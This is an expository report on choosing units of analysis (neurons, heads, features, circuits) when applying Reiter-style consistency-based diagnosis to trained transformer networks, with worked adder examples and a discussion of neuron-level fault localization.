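# Choosing the unit of analysis when diagnosing a trained network: neurons, heads, features or circuits

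## Background: the parts of a network and the logic of diagnosis

Model-based diagnosis is a branch of artificial intelligence that looks for faults in a system by comparing what the system did with a description of how it should work. If the two disagree, at least one part must be misbehaving, and the task is to identify which parts could be responsible. The consistency-based form of the method was developed in the 1970s and 1980s, largely through work on electronic hardware. It needs a description of the system, a record of some observed behaviour, and a finite list of the parts that might have failed, which for an engineered device can be taken from the design drawings.

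A trained neural network does not come with design drawings that show its parts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms the network learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those mechanisms after training. They have proposed several ways of dividing a network into parts: single neurons, attention heads, learned "features", circuits, and the variables of a hypothesized algorithm. The choice matters because a diagnosis can only trace a fault to one of the parts in the chosen division.

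### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations grouped into layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, applies a nonlinear function and passes on the result. The list of numbers a layer computes for a given input is its activation, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Activations vary with the input even after training ends and the weights are fixed.

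Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. It begins by converting each token into a vector, the embedding, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block makes two additions to the vector x at a given position:

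x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step also uses the vectors at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron. After the last block, a matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

The running total x is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream through one linear map and "writes" to it through another. What a layer writes stays available to every later layer, unless a layer in between writes the negative of it.

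An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from one position to another. At a given position, the head computes a "query" vector and compares it, by dot product, with a "key" vector from every position up to that point. It converts the results into weights that sum to one. Then it computes a "value" vector at each of those positions, takes their weighted average, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. Each head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Software usually stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one big matrix, which makes it look as if the heads mix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same calculation as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and summing the outputs. Heads in the same layer therefore do not affect each other, and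 a head can influence only heads in later layers, through the stream.

The MLP handles each position separately. Its first matrix maps the stream vector to a wider hidden vector, typically four times as wide. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry of the hidden vector separately, and a second matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream. The entries of the hidden vector are the neurons. Since the second matrix is linear, the MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron, and each term is the neuron's value times a fixed vector belonging to that neuron. Like a head, then, a neuron adds its own term to the stream. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units that interpretability researchers study, uses "neuron" more broadly for any single coordinate of a layer's output, inside an MLP or not.

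Many neurons have to share the residual stream's limited dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLPs contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

The terms written to the stream add up exactly, but how strongly a later layer responds to one of them depends on all the others. This is because a transformer normally rescales the stream vector before each layer reads it (layer normalization), by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues leave this operation out, reasoning that everything except the varying scale can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

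Features and circuits are things researchers look for inside a network, rather than parts specified by its architecture. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, usually as a direction in activation space. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's units and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour.

### Ablation and activation patching

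Observing a unit while the network runs can show that its activation correlates with a behaviour. To test whether the unit contributes to that behaviour, researchers change the activation and let the rest of the computation proceed.

The simpler intervention is ablation, which overwrites the activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The usual choices are zero and the unit's mean over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled because zero is not a special value for an activation. Ablation is imprecise with either value. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations also carry the information that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a location. Ablating a unit that matters for any of this may spoil the answer.

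Activation patching is more selective because the replacement value comes from another run of the same network on a carefully chosen prompt. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved one. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP output carries information about the landmark, since only the landmark differs between the prompts. A sweep repeats this for every part of interest. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "Il Colosseo è dentro" would trace the language of the sentence instead.

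Mueller and colleagues express the size of such an effect in the notation of causal mediation analysis, which studies how intermediate variables transmit an influence. Let m be a measure of the output, such as the difference between two logits, and let z be the activation under study, with natural value z₁ on input x and substitute value z₂. The indirect effect is then

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

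where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has forced.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Suppose a clean prompt produces the behaviour and a corrupt prompt does not. Copying corrupt activations into the clean run ("noising") tests whether a part is necessary for the behaviour, while copying clean activations into the corrupt run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Noising identifies both the head and the neuron, as well as the two words' embeddings, because corrupting any of them makes the completion fail. Denoising the head and the neuron one at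 a time identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" at a position where "Peace" is still missing.

The head and the embedding of "Peace" act like the two inputs of an AND gate. For an OR gate, where either input is enough, the results are reversed. Denoising either input restores the behaviour, but noising only one changes nothing. Patching parts one at a time, with only noising or only denoising, can therefore miss a part that matters.

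Patching establishes a result only for the prompts used. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stricter causal standards in interpretability, explains that an intervention that produces refusals shows that changing the activation at that place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism. Patching also doesn't identify what the units are, because the experimenter has to pick a target before starting. Heimersheim and Nanda list the whole residual stream at one position, the output of an MLP, a head, a neuron and a learned feature as possible targets.

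### Reiter's theory of diagnosis

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gives a standard formulation of the logic of diagnosis. Diagnostic programs of the time, such as the medical program MYCIN, often relied on experts' rules of thumb. Such a rule might be that a certain symptom indicates a certain failure in 90% of cases. Reiter wanted instead to derive the possible faults from a system's design and observed behaviour alone.

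In his theory a system is a pair. The first member, SD, is the system description: a set of logical sentences stating how the components connect and how each behaves when normal. The second, COMPONENTS, is a finite set of names. A component, then, is a part that a diagnosis can declare normal or abnormal. The observations, OBS, are further sentences, such as a report of the inputs and outputs on one occasion. A special predicate, AB(c), means "component c is abnormal", and it normally enters the system description in sentences like this one:

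and-gate(x) ∧ ¬AB(x) → out(x) = and(in1(x), in2(x))

If x is an AND gate and is not abnormal, its output is the AND of its two inputs. This rule doesn't specify what an abnormal gate does, so we don't need a list of the ways gates can break. Rules of this form also apply outside electronics. Another of Reiter's examples is that an adult's heart rate normally lies between 70 and 90 beats per minute.

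If SD and OBS together contradict the assumption that every component is normal, something is wrong with the system. Usually, assuming that some of the components are normal is enough to produce the contradiction. A *conflict set* is a set of components that cannot all be normal, given SD and OBS. Reiter took the idea from Johan de Kleer's work in the 1970s on troubleshooting electronics. Adding components to a conflict set gives another conflict set, so the informative ones are the minimal ones, which stop being conflict sets if any component is removed.

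A *diagnosis* is a minimal set Δ of components for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c not in Δ}

is consistent. Declaring everything broken would restore consistency too, provided SD and OBS do not contradict each other on their own, but it would be useless. Reiter therefore adopts what he calls the principle of parsimony and blames no more than he has to. "Minimal" here means that no smaller set *inside* Δ would serve. A diagnosis with two members can stand alongside a diagnosis with one, provided that it does not contain the smaller one.

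Reiter's main theorem states that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them and contains nothing from outside them. The minimal conflict sets are enough to calculate the diagnoses. Every conflict set contains at least one abnormal component, so an adequate explanation has to include at least one component from each, and parsimony removes any component the explanation doesn't need.

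Reiter also gave a procedure for computing diagnoses, which calls a theorem prover for one conflict set at a time and builds a tree of partial hitting sets. In *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that one of the procedure's shortcuts for pruning the tree could discard genuine diagnoses, and they fixed it by letting branches share nodes. The error did not affect Reiter's definitions or theorem.

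### A full adder with two wrong outputs

Reiter's running example is a full adder, which adds three binary digits and returns a sum digit and a carry digit. It has five gates. X1 and X2 compute exclusive-or (1 if exactly one input is 1), A1 and A2 compute AND, and O1 computes OR. Suppose the inputs a, b and c are 1, 0 and 1. If all five gates are normal, the values are as follows.

| Gate | Inputs | Normal output |
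|---|---|---|
| X1 (exclusive-or) | a = 1, b = 0 | 1 |
| X2 (exclusive-or) | output of X1 = 1, c = 1 | 0, the sum digit |
| A1 (AND) | a = 1, b = 0 | 0 |
| A2 (AND) | c = 1, output of X1 = 1 | 1 |
| O1 (OR) | output of A2 = 1, output of A1 = 0 | 1, the carry digit |

That is correct, because 1 + 0 + 1 is two, or 10 in binary, which gives sum digit 0 and carry digit 1. But the physical adder returns sum 1 and carry 0, so both outputs are wrong.

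Each wrong output yields a conflict. For the sum, if X1 is normal, it outputs 1, and X2 then receives 1 and 1. If X2 is also normal, it must output 0, but the observed digit is 1. X1 and X2 therefore cannot both be normal, so {X1, X2} is a conflict set. The set is minimal because assuming that either gate alone is normal produces no contradiction.

For the carry, a normal X1 again outputs 1. A normal A2 then receives two 1s and outputs 1, and a normal O1, with a 1 among its inputs, also outputs 1. The observed carry is 0, so {X1, A2, O1} is a conflict set. A1 is not in the set because an OR gate with one input at 1 outputs 1 whatever its other input is. The predicted carry of 1 can't be derived without assuming that all three gates are normal, so this set is also minimal.

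There are no other minimal conflict sets. Adding gates to these two gives ten conflict sets in all, out of the 32 subsets of the five gates. (Reiter puts the number at 12, apparently counting twice the two sets that contain both minimal ones.)

Each diagnosis must include a gate from {X1, X2} and a gate from {X1, A2, O1}. X1 belongs to both sets, so {X1} is a diagnosis by itself. Without X1, a diagnosis needs X2 from the first set and either A2 or O1 from the second, so the only other diagnoses are {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}.

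All three diagnoses fit the observations. If X1 is broken and outputs 0, then X2 receives 0 and 1 and correctly outputs 1, A2 receives 1 and 0 and outputs 0, and O1 receives two zeros and outputs 0. This one fault explains both wrong digits. In the other two diagnoses, X1 works, X2 is broken and gives the wrong sum, and a second fault, in A2 or O1, gives the wrong carry. The logic doesn't rank the three diagnoses, but Reiter notes that if components fail independently, people generally judge a single fault more likely than a pair.

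Measurements can separate them. If X1 is the only broken gate, it must output 0, because otherwise a working X2 could not have output 1. Under either double fault, X1 outputs 1. A technician who measures 1 on that wire can therefore rule out {X1}. Measuring the output of A2 then leaves {X2, A2} if the reading is 0 and {X2, O1} if it is 1.

A1 could be broken even though no diagnosis names it, because the observations are compatible with a fault there but give no reason to suspect one. De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990) took up this distinction between the minimal sets and the full range of possible faults in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*. When a description states only normal behaviour, as the adder's does, adding broken components to a diagnosis always gives another possible state of the system, so the minimal sets summarize all the rest.

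The summary fails once the description also limits how components can break. Their example is a chain of two inverters, gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The input is 0 and the output should be 0, but the observed output is 1. Without limits on how an inverter can break, either or both could be at fault. But if a broken inverter can only stick at 0 or pass its input through unchanged, they cannot both be broken, although either one can. A broken second inverter could output 1 only by passing through a 1 from the first. The first inverter's input is 0, so it outputs 1 if it works and 0 if it is broken in either way. The implications of calling a component "abnormal" therefore depend entirely on how the system description defines the term.

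### What goes on the list?

A neural network is in some respects far easier to diagnose than the adder. The technician has to open the adder and find the wire, whereas anyone who has a network's weights can read and overwrite any activation on any input. They also know how the network's parts are connected, down to each multiplication.

Diagnosis cannot find faults of behaviour if the components are the individual multiplications, additions and nonlinear functions, and the system description is the laws of arithmetic together with the weights. When a network places the Colosseum in Paris, it has still done every multiplication correctly, barring a hardware fault. The assumption that all the components are normal therefore never contradicts the observations, and in Reiter's theory the only diagnosis is then the empty set. De Kleer and colleagues describe diagnosis as finding out why "a correctly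 designed system" does not function as intended, where the explanation is that the particular specimen departs from its design. The network in the example departs from what its makers wanted, but they never wrote that down as a design for its parts.

The list of components therefore can't consist of raw arithmetic, and Reiter's theory doesn't explain how to choose them. By his own account, it requires "a fixed, a priori enumeration of the system components which might fail", and for that reason it could not handle bridge faults, in which two wires touch that the design keeps apart. Interpretability researchers do list components for their own purposes. *Weight Patching* (2026), which describes a method for tracing a model's behaviour to particular weights, takes all the attention heads and MLP neurons as candidates. Mueller and colleagues treat the right unit of analysis as an open question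 and compare half a dozen answers. Sharkey and colleagues ask how to carve a network "at its joints", and doubt that its architectural divisions are the right places to divide it.

For the adder, COMPONENTS is {X1, X2, A1, A2, O1}, which took little thought to choose. What would the set contain if the system were a trained network?

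## What diagnosis requires of a component

The people who built diagnostic programs in the 1980s found that the same method could give a precise answer, a vague one or none, depending on how they had divided the device into parts. Their experience suggests five requirements for a useful list of components. These requirements are this report's own summary, since no single paper in the field states all five.

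- Enumerable: the components form a finite list that exists before the diagnosis begins.
- Typed: each component has defined inputs and outputs, a range of values for each, and a law of behaviour that it shares with every component of its kind.
- Complete: the list of components and connections accounts for every influence in the system.
- Separable: a component can be abnormal while the others keep their normal behaviour.
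- Normed: there is a statement of what each component should do, against which its behaviour can count as abnormal.

### A finite list and a law for each kind of part

The first requirement follows from Reiter's definition of COMPONENTS. In *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, a survey of the diagnostic programs of the time, Hamscher and Davis (1987) point out that, in practice, the choice of components determines which faults a program can propose. A circuit board can fail because a strip of its metal etching cracks, but a program whose model lists only the chips will never suggest that fault.

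They offer two rules for deciding how fine the list should be. There is little point in listing the transistors on a chip separately, since nobody repairs a chip, or in separating two faults that the available measurements can't tell apart. The right level of detail therefore depends on the available repairs and measurements as well as on the device. By the same reasoning, a researcher who can edit single weights in a network can use a finer list than someone who can only choose between two finished models.

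Each component needs a rule as well as a name, because we can't predict behaviour from names alone. In the full adder, one rule covered every AND gate. In 1982 de Kleer and Brown, who were writing a program to predict how devices such as pressure regulators respond to a disturbance, set a condition on such rules. They worried that whoever described a device might include the answer in the description. If the model of a valve already includes what the valve does in this particular regulator, the program has nothing left to work out. They therefore required component models to be free of context, so that one library of models would serve for many devices, including ones nobody had yet analysed. They called this the "no-function-in-structure" principle.

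Their example is a light switch. Suppose it is modeled by the rule that current flows when the switch is on and not when it is off. This is true of the switches in most offices, but not of switches in general. With two switches in series, one can be on while no current flows, because the other is off. The better law is that current flows through a switch only if the switch is closed and there is a potential to drive the current.

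A bad law of this kind makes a diagnosis blame a working part. If the two switches are in series, with the first on and the second off, no current flows. Under the office rule, a normal switch that is on must carry current, so the first switch cannot be normal. That switch alone then forms a conflict set, and every diagnosis has to include it even though it works. Labels for the parts of a neural network carry the same risk. If a researcher finds that a unit responds to Paris in a set of sentences about cities, the label "responds to Paris" may, like the office rule, be true in those sentences and false elsewhere.

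### A connection missing from the diagram

In *Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning* (1983), Davis worked through a fault that could not be described in terms of the listed components. The device added two six-bit numbers using six slices, numbered here from 0. Slice 2 added the fours digits, slice 4 added the sixteens digits, and each slice passed a carry to the next.

Given 21 + 19, the adder returned 36 instead of 40. Three single faults could explain this: slice 1 might fail to pass on its carry, slice 2 might add wrongly, or the wire bringing slice 2 the fours digit of the first number might be faulty. To choose among them, Davis tried 1 + 19, and the adder returned 4 instead of 20. The missing 16 suggested a fault in slice 4 or in the wire bringing it the sixteens digit of the second number. Neither was among the first three candidates, so no single faulty component could explain both results.

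The cause was a splash of solder joining two wires that the design keeps apart, and every gate worked correctly. Reiter said that his theory did not cover this kind of fault, called a bridge fault. In this family of chips, two joined wires both carry 0 if either of them should. One of the wires carried the fours digit of the first number to slice 2, and the other lay inside slice 4. In the first sum, the wire in slice 4 was at 0 and pulled the fours digit down from 1 to 0, so the adder in effect computed 17 + 19. In the second sum, the fours digit was 0 and pulled the wire in slice 4 down to 0, which removed 16 from the answer.

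Reiter's method would have produced a diagnosis here because it allows double faults. It could have diagnosed faults in both slice 2 and slice 4, which fits both sums but is wrong. Hamscher and Davis warn that a fault outside the model usually looks like several faults at once, or like a fault that comes and goes.

Davis's program first assumed that a single component had failed, but dropped that assumption when the two lists of suspects did not overlap. It then looked for pairs of wires that might be bridged, in which each wire carried a wrong 0 in one test while the other carried a correct 0. It used a second description of the device, giving the physical layout of the board, to eliminate pairs whose pins were not next to each other. Two possible bridges remained, and testing two more sums, 0 + 4 and 4 + 0, showed which one was the fault.

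Davis explains the difficulty in terms of what he calls locality. On the board, the fault is one short wire between neighbouring pins. In the functional diagram, the same fault links two distant slices and acts as an extra AND gate whose output feeds both. A change can be small and local in one description of a device and neither in another. Davis concludes that part of the skill in choosing a representation is finding one in which the fault is local.

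The influence missing from a description can be something other than a wire, such as timing. Kuhn and de Kleer, in *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models*, give the example of two logic gates that are both slow to pass on their signals. Each gate is within its specification and behaves correctly when tested alone, but when they are used together their delays add up and the circuit gives a wrong output. Because the tests have cleared every component, no choice of abnormal components makes the observations consistent with the description, so in Reiter's terms no diagnosis exists. They cite the Mars Polar Lander as a probable real case. When one of its legs deployed, a touch sensor produced a spike of noise, the software registered the spike as a landing, and the engines shut off about 40 metres above the ground.

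One way to diagnose faults that arise from interactions is to let any set of components count as abnormal, even when each member is normal. This requires no advance knowledge of the interaction, but the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of components. Three components have seven non-empty subsets, and twenty have more than a million.

### Faults that stay in one place

A diagnosis labels some components abnormal and all the others normal. If a fault in one component always made its neighbours abnormal too, a diagnosis that only one component is abnormal could never be true.

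Another circuit from Hamscher and Davis shows how a diagnosis can depend on this. Three multipliers each compute 3 × 2. One adder sums the first two products and a second adder sums the last two, so both should return 12. The first returns 10 and the second returns 12. If only the middle multiplier were broken, the first adder's 10 would mean that the multiplier had returned 4, but the second adder's 12 would mean that it had returned 6. It can't have returned both, so the only possible single faults are in the first multiplier and the first adder.

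The argument assumes that the second adder still works when the middle multiplier breaks. If a broken multiplier could also disturb that adder, the adder might have output 12 for 4 + 6, so a correct output would not rule out a fault in any component.

Real faults do spread. Hamscher and Davis mention digital gates that break and pull down their own inputs, which looks like separate faults in all the gates that feed them. They also describe influences that are too small to matter between any two parts but add up across many. Two gates on a chip barely affect each other through the power supply, but all the gates together may draw enough current to make its voltage fluctuate.

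Adding every such influence to the system description would connect each component to the symptom by some roundabout path, so a diagnostic program would have to treat every component as a possible cause. But omitting a path makes a whole class of faults impossible to find. Davis calls this a dilemma, and his program handles it by starting with the model that has the fewest paths and allowing more only when it meets a contradiction.

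Completeness and separability are therefore in tension, and transformers are a difficult case. Hamscher and Davis found that the programs that coped with hundreds or thousands of components owed much of their success to sparse connections running mainly in one direction. A transformer's connections run in one direction and are easy to list completely, but they are very dense, because every layer can read what all the earlier ones wrote to the residual stream.

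Hidden state also makes diagnosis harder. A memory chip with 1,024 one-bit words outputs only one word at a time. When a component's output depends on something it stored earlier, a strange output may be a fault now or a correct response to an earlier mistake. To tell which, one has to work out what the component did at the earlier step, but that depends on whether it was working, which is what one is trying to find out. Hamscher and Davis suggest either observing the intermediate state or merging the parts involved into one larger component. Hidden state is less of a problem in networks than in chips, since a researcher can record every activation.

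### Half-adders instead of gates

Treating the full adder's gates as its components is a choice. Hamscher and Davis say one can model a digital device with chips as components and wires as connections, or with logic gates as components and electrical contact as the connection. They call these "two equally valid representations" and note that the two produce different suspects.

The full adder shows how different the results can be. A half-adder takes two binary digits and returns their sum digit and carry. Davis's six-bit adder used slices made of two half-adders and an OR gate, and the five gates group in the same way. H1 is X1 and A1, H2 is X2 and A2, and O1 stays on its own. The inputs are again 1, 0 and 1, and the outputs are again a sum of 1 and a carry of 0, both wrong.

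If H1 is normal, it adds 1 and 0 and returns sum 1 and carry 0. H2 then receives 1 and 1. If H2 is also normal, it returns sum 0 and carry 1, but the observed sum is 1, so {H1, H2} is a conflict set. The wrong carry gives {H1, H2, O1}, which is not minimal because it contains the first set. The only minimal conflict set has two members, so there are two diagnoses.

| | Gates as components | Half-adders as components |
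|---|---|---|
| Components | X1, X2, A1, A2, O1 | H1, H2, O1 |
| Minimal conflict sets | {X1, X2} and {X1, A2, O1} | {H1, H2} |
| Diagnoses | {X1}, {X2, A2}, {X2, O1} | {H1}, {H2} |

The device, inputs and outputs are the same in both columns. With gates, {X1} is the only single-fault diagnosis, which is a reason to favour it. With half-adders, the double fault {X2, A2} becomes a single fault in H2, so there are two single-fault diagnoses and no such reason to prefer either.

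The coarser list also needs less measurement. A reading of 1 on the wire between the half-adders leaves only {H2}, whereas diagnosing by gates took a second reading. But if gates X2 and O1 have failed, the diagnosis is still {H2}, because an abnormal H2 could have produced both wrong digits on its own. The technician replaces H2, and the adder still gets the carry wrong because O1 is still broken.

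Merging components can mislead in subtler ways. *Automatic component abstraction for Model-Based Diagnosis on relational models* (Torta and Torasso, 2013) considers a small circuit in which two buffers (gates that should pass their input on unchanged) feed a NAND gate, whose output goes to two inverters. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Both circuit inputs are 0, so both circuit outputs should be 0, but they are 1. Suppose a broken gate always outputs 1. At the level of single gates, the smallest diagnoses are that both buffers are broken or that both inverters are.

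Merging the buffers and the NAND gate into one component, which is abnormal if any gate in it is, changes the preferred diagnosis to a single fault in that component, since the broken inverters still count as two faults. When the technician looks inside for the one broken gate, none of the three can explain the outputs by itself. Preferring fewer faults has led the technician away from both correct answers. Torta and Torasso prove that merging preserves all the relevant diagnostic information exactly when it combines only those states of the parts that one could not tell apart using the available observations. The boundaries of their merged components therefore depend on where one can measure.

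### Several levels at once, and units that are not objects

Engineers can combine several levels of detail in one diagnosis. In hierarchical diagnosis, a program first solves the problem with a few large components, then looks inside only those it hasn't ruled out. Mozetič (1991), in *Hierarchical Model-Based Diagnosis*, applied this to a model of the heart's electrical activity, which related 943 possible failures, single and multiple, to 5,240 descriptions of electrocardiograms. Diagnosis with four levels of detail was about 20 times faster than with the most detailed level alone. He argues that, with a suitable hierarchy, search time grows with the logarithm of the number of possible states, whereas testing the states one by one takes time proportional to their number.

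Hierarchical diagnosis works only if the levels fit together, and Mozetič states formal conditions for this. Hamscher and Davis recommend strict nesting, in which each small part belongs to exactly one larger part. If there is only one fault, clearing a larger part then clears everything inside it. Davis's functional description had this form, with no component used in more than one way. If a small part belonged to two larger parts, a healthy result from one would not show that the small part did its job in the other.

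There may also be no good way to draw boundaries around physical parts. In *Qualitative process theory*, Forbus (1993) recalls working from 1979 on a program to train operators of steam propulsion plants. He borrowed de Kleer's approach, which explains a device through its components. It worked very well for one valve, in a demonstration that took two weeks to build, but he spent the next two months trying to model other parts of the plant this way, mostly without success. One reason was that engineers explain a steam plant by physical processes, which cross component boundaries. A flow of heat, for instance, involves both the thing it leaves and the thing it enters. Forbus went on to develop a theory whose basic units are processes such as flows and phase changes.

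Consistency-based diagnosis can treat part of a neural network as a component even if that part is spread over many neurons or several layers, as long as it has its own law of behaviour. Struss (1991), in *A Theory of Model Simplification and Abstraction for Diagnosis*, prefers the term "behavioral constituent" to "component" because it covers processes and abstract functions as well as physical objects. He requires only a set of variables local to the constituent and a relation specifying which combinations of their values can occur.

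### Does the logic need all this?

Reiter's definitions are much less demanding than the five requirements. He lets a system description include AB(c₁) → AB(c₂), which means that if c₁ is faulty, so is c₂, and this makes separability optional. He also remarks that distinct inputs and outputs are features of digital circuits and many other artifacts, not of his general theory. Torta and Torasso also leave direction out of their definition of a component, because fluid can flow through a pipe either way. On this view, the five requirements describe electronics more than diagnosis in general.

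The objection is right about what the logic permits, but without these properties the method often runs correctly and narrows down very little. Hamscher and Davis illustrate this with two resistors in series between a point at 10 volts and a point at 0. Each should have a resistance of 1 ohm, so the voltage between them should be 5, but it is 1. Either the first resistor has risen to 9 ohms, or the second has fallen to a ninth of an ohm, or both have changed. The conflict set contains both resistors, so the whole circuit is suspect. Resistors have no input side and output side, so one cannot trace a wrong value upstream. In larger circuits of this kind, a single predicted voltage may depend on most of the components, and all of those become suspects.

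Dependent faults cause a similar problem. Suppose the components of the full adder are its gates, and we add the sentence that a fault in X1 always causes one in X2. {X1} is then no longer a diagnosis, because X1 can't be the only abnormal gate. Three double faults remain: {X1, X2}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. The theory handles the dependence without difficulty, but it no longer offers a simple explanation with a single fault.

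Struss describes a program for diagnosing power converters that contain thyristors, which are semiconductor switches that a pulse turns on. The components had inputs, outputs and a law, but when the program had only a textbook model of a normal thyristor, it flagged every component as possibly faulty. A human expert could pick out the faulty one from the same information. Struss's program did better once it also had models of the two common ways in which thyristors fail, conducting like a wire or blocking like an open switch. If a thyristor's behaviour fitted neither, the program classified it as working. This method works only if the list of failures is complete, and Struss argues that one can never be certain of that.

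These requirements, except for completeness, are best treated as matters of degree. A list of components that falls short on one of the others can still yield valid diagnoses, but these are likely to be larger, more numerous or less useful to whoever has to make the repair. A list that omits an influence can produce a false diagnosis, as with the bridge fault, or no diagnosis at all.

### Abnormal by what standard?

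Davis treats every fault as a difference between a device "as it is and as it should be". The standard for the adder is its design, which specifies how each gate should behave, while the standard for a heart comes from studying other hearts. Both standards come from outside the specimen being examined.

Every part of a trained network, from a single multiplication to an attention head, always computes what the weights specify. If we describe a head by the function it actually computes, it will count as normal on every input, even when the network's answer is bad. Calling a component abnormal therefore requires some other standard for what it should compute.

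People can set a norm for the output by ruling that the Colosseum belongs in Rome, but that norm applies to the network as a whole. If no other norm is available, the network is the only item on the list that has one, and the diagnosis can only be that the network is faulty. The adder's wrong digits could be traced to gate X1 because each gate had its own norm, and together those norms predicted the correct digits.

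Another source of norms is a part's usual behaviour. One could record a unit's activation on many inputs that the network handles well and call large departures abnormal. This provides a norm for anything one can measure, but an unusual activation is not necessarily wrong. Mozetič notes that in medicine a response that counts as abnormal under some conditions may be the body's normal reaction to others. For example, a fast pulse may be abnormal in a patient at rest but normal in someone who has just run upstairs. Similarly, unusual activations may be the right response to an unusual prompt. Conversely, a network that has learned a falsehood may state it with ordinary activations.

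Mozetič's own approach treats normal and abnormal states alike. His models specify what one would observe in each state, and diagnosis means finding the states that match the observations. Even his label "ok" means only that a component behaves normally in the case at hand, since a component with broken parts may still give the right output. This approach avoids the need for a general definition of healthy, but it requires a list of every component's possible states and how the component behaves in each.

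The remaining possibility is to take the norm from a hypothesis about what the part is for. A researcher might propose that a unit represents the city where a landmark stands. The unit is then abnormal if it represents Paris when the prompt is about the Colosseum. Like a gate's norm, this one is specific to a part and can predict an output. But unlike a gate's specification, it is a guess made after the network was built, so when the unit departs from it, the guess may be wrong.

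Struss's formal framework lists a model's assumptions separately, so a diagnosis can retract some of them as well as declare components faulty. An engineer would normally suspect the adder before its design. For a trained network, the weights are known exactly and the description is conjecture, so there is usually more reason to suspect the description.

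## Neurons: why no decomposition is privileged

The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers come close to being a ready-made list of components. The architecture fixes their number before anyone studies the network. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Every neuron also follows the same kind of law. In the simplest design, a neuron computes

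h = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the vector that the layer reads from the residual stream, w is the neuron's own row of weights, b is a constant and σ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero.

The rule that determines a neuron's activation from its inputs is exact, so describing an MLP neuron by neuron leaves out nothing it does. A researcher can also overwrite one neuron without changing the others in its layer, and the same rules still determine the activations in later layers from the changed input. But these rules give no standard for judging when a neuron is malfunctioning, because its activation always conforms to them. Software engineering researchers have instead judged neurons by the whole network's answers.

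### Ranking neurons by their part in errors

Programmers often look for a bug by comparing passed and failed tests. A line of code that runs in most failed tests and few passed ones is a good place to start. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, applied this idea, known as spectrum-based fault localization, to image classifiers, with neurons in place of lines of code.

For each neuron in the hidden layers, they count the test images on which the neuron is active (its value exceeds a threshold) and the network's answer is wrong, A_w, or right, A_r. They make the same two counts for images on which the neuron is inactive, I_w and I_r. Three formulas from software testing turn the counts into a suspiciousness score:

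Tarantula = p / (p + q), where p = A_w / (A_w + I_w) and q = A_r / (A_r + I_r)

Ochiai = A_w / √((A_w + I_w)(A_w + A_r))

D* = A_w³ / (A_r + I_w)

Suppose a network gets 20 of 100 images wrong, and a neuron is active on 16 of those 20 and on 40 of the 80 it gets right. Then p is 0.8, q is 0.5 and the Tarantula score is about 0.62. A neuron that was active at the same rate on both groups would score 0.5.

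Eniser and colleagues tested the rankings indirectly, because nobody knew which neurons in the test networks were at fault. They took images that a network classified correctly, altered the pixels slightly to raise the activations of the most suspicious neurons, and measured how often the network still classified the images correctly. They used three networks trained on handwritten digits and three trained on small photographs. In one of the digit networks, raising the activation of the neuron that Ochiai ranked highest cut accuracy to 16%, compared with 59% for neurons picked at random. Tarantula and Ochiai beat random choice on all six networks, while D* did so only on the digit networks.

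This shows that neurons that tend to be active during errors can help cause them, but these neurons may still be working properly. Suppose a network misreads some untidy 3s as 8s. Eniser and colleagues count separately for each class of image, so among the 3s, a neuron that detects closed loops would be active mainly on the failures. It would get a high score for detecting loops in images that appear to have them. Increasing its activation would then make the network misread more 3s as 8s, which would count as a success for the method in the test.

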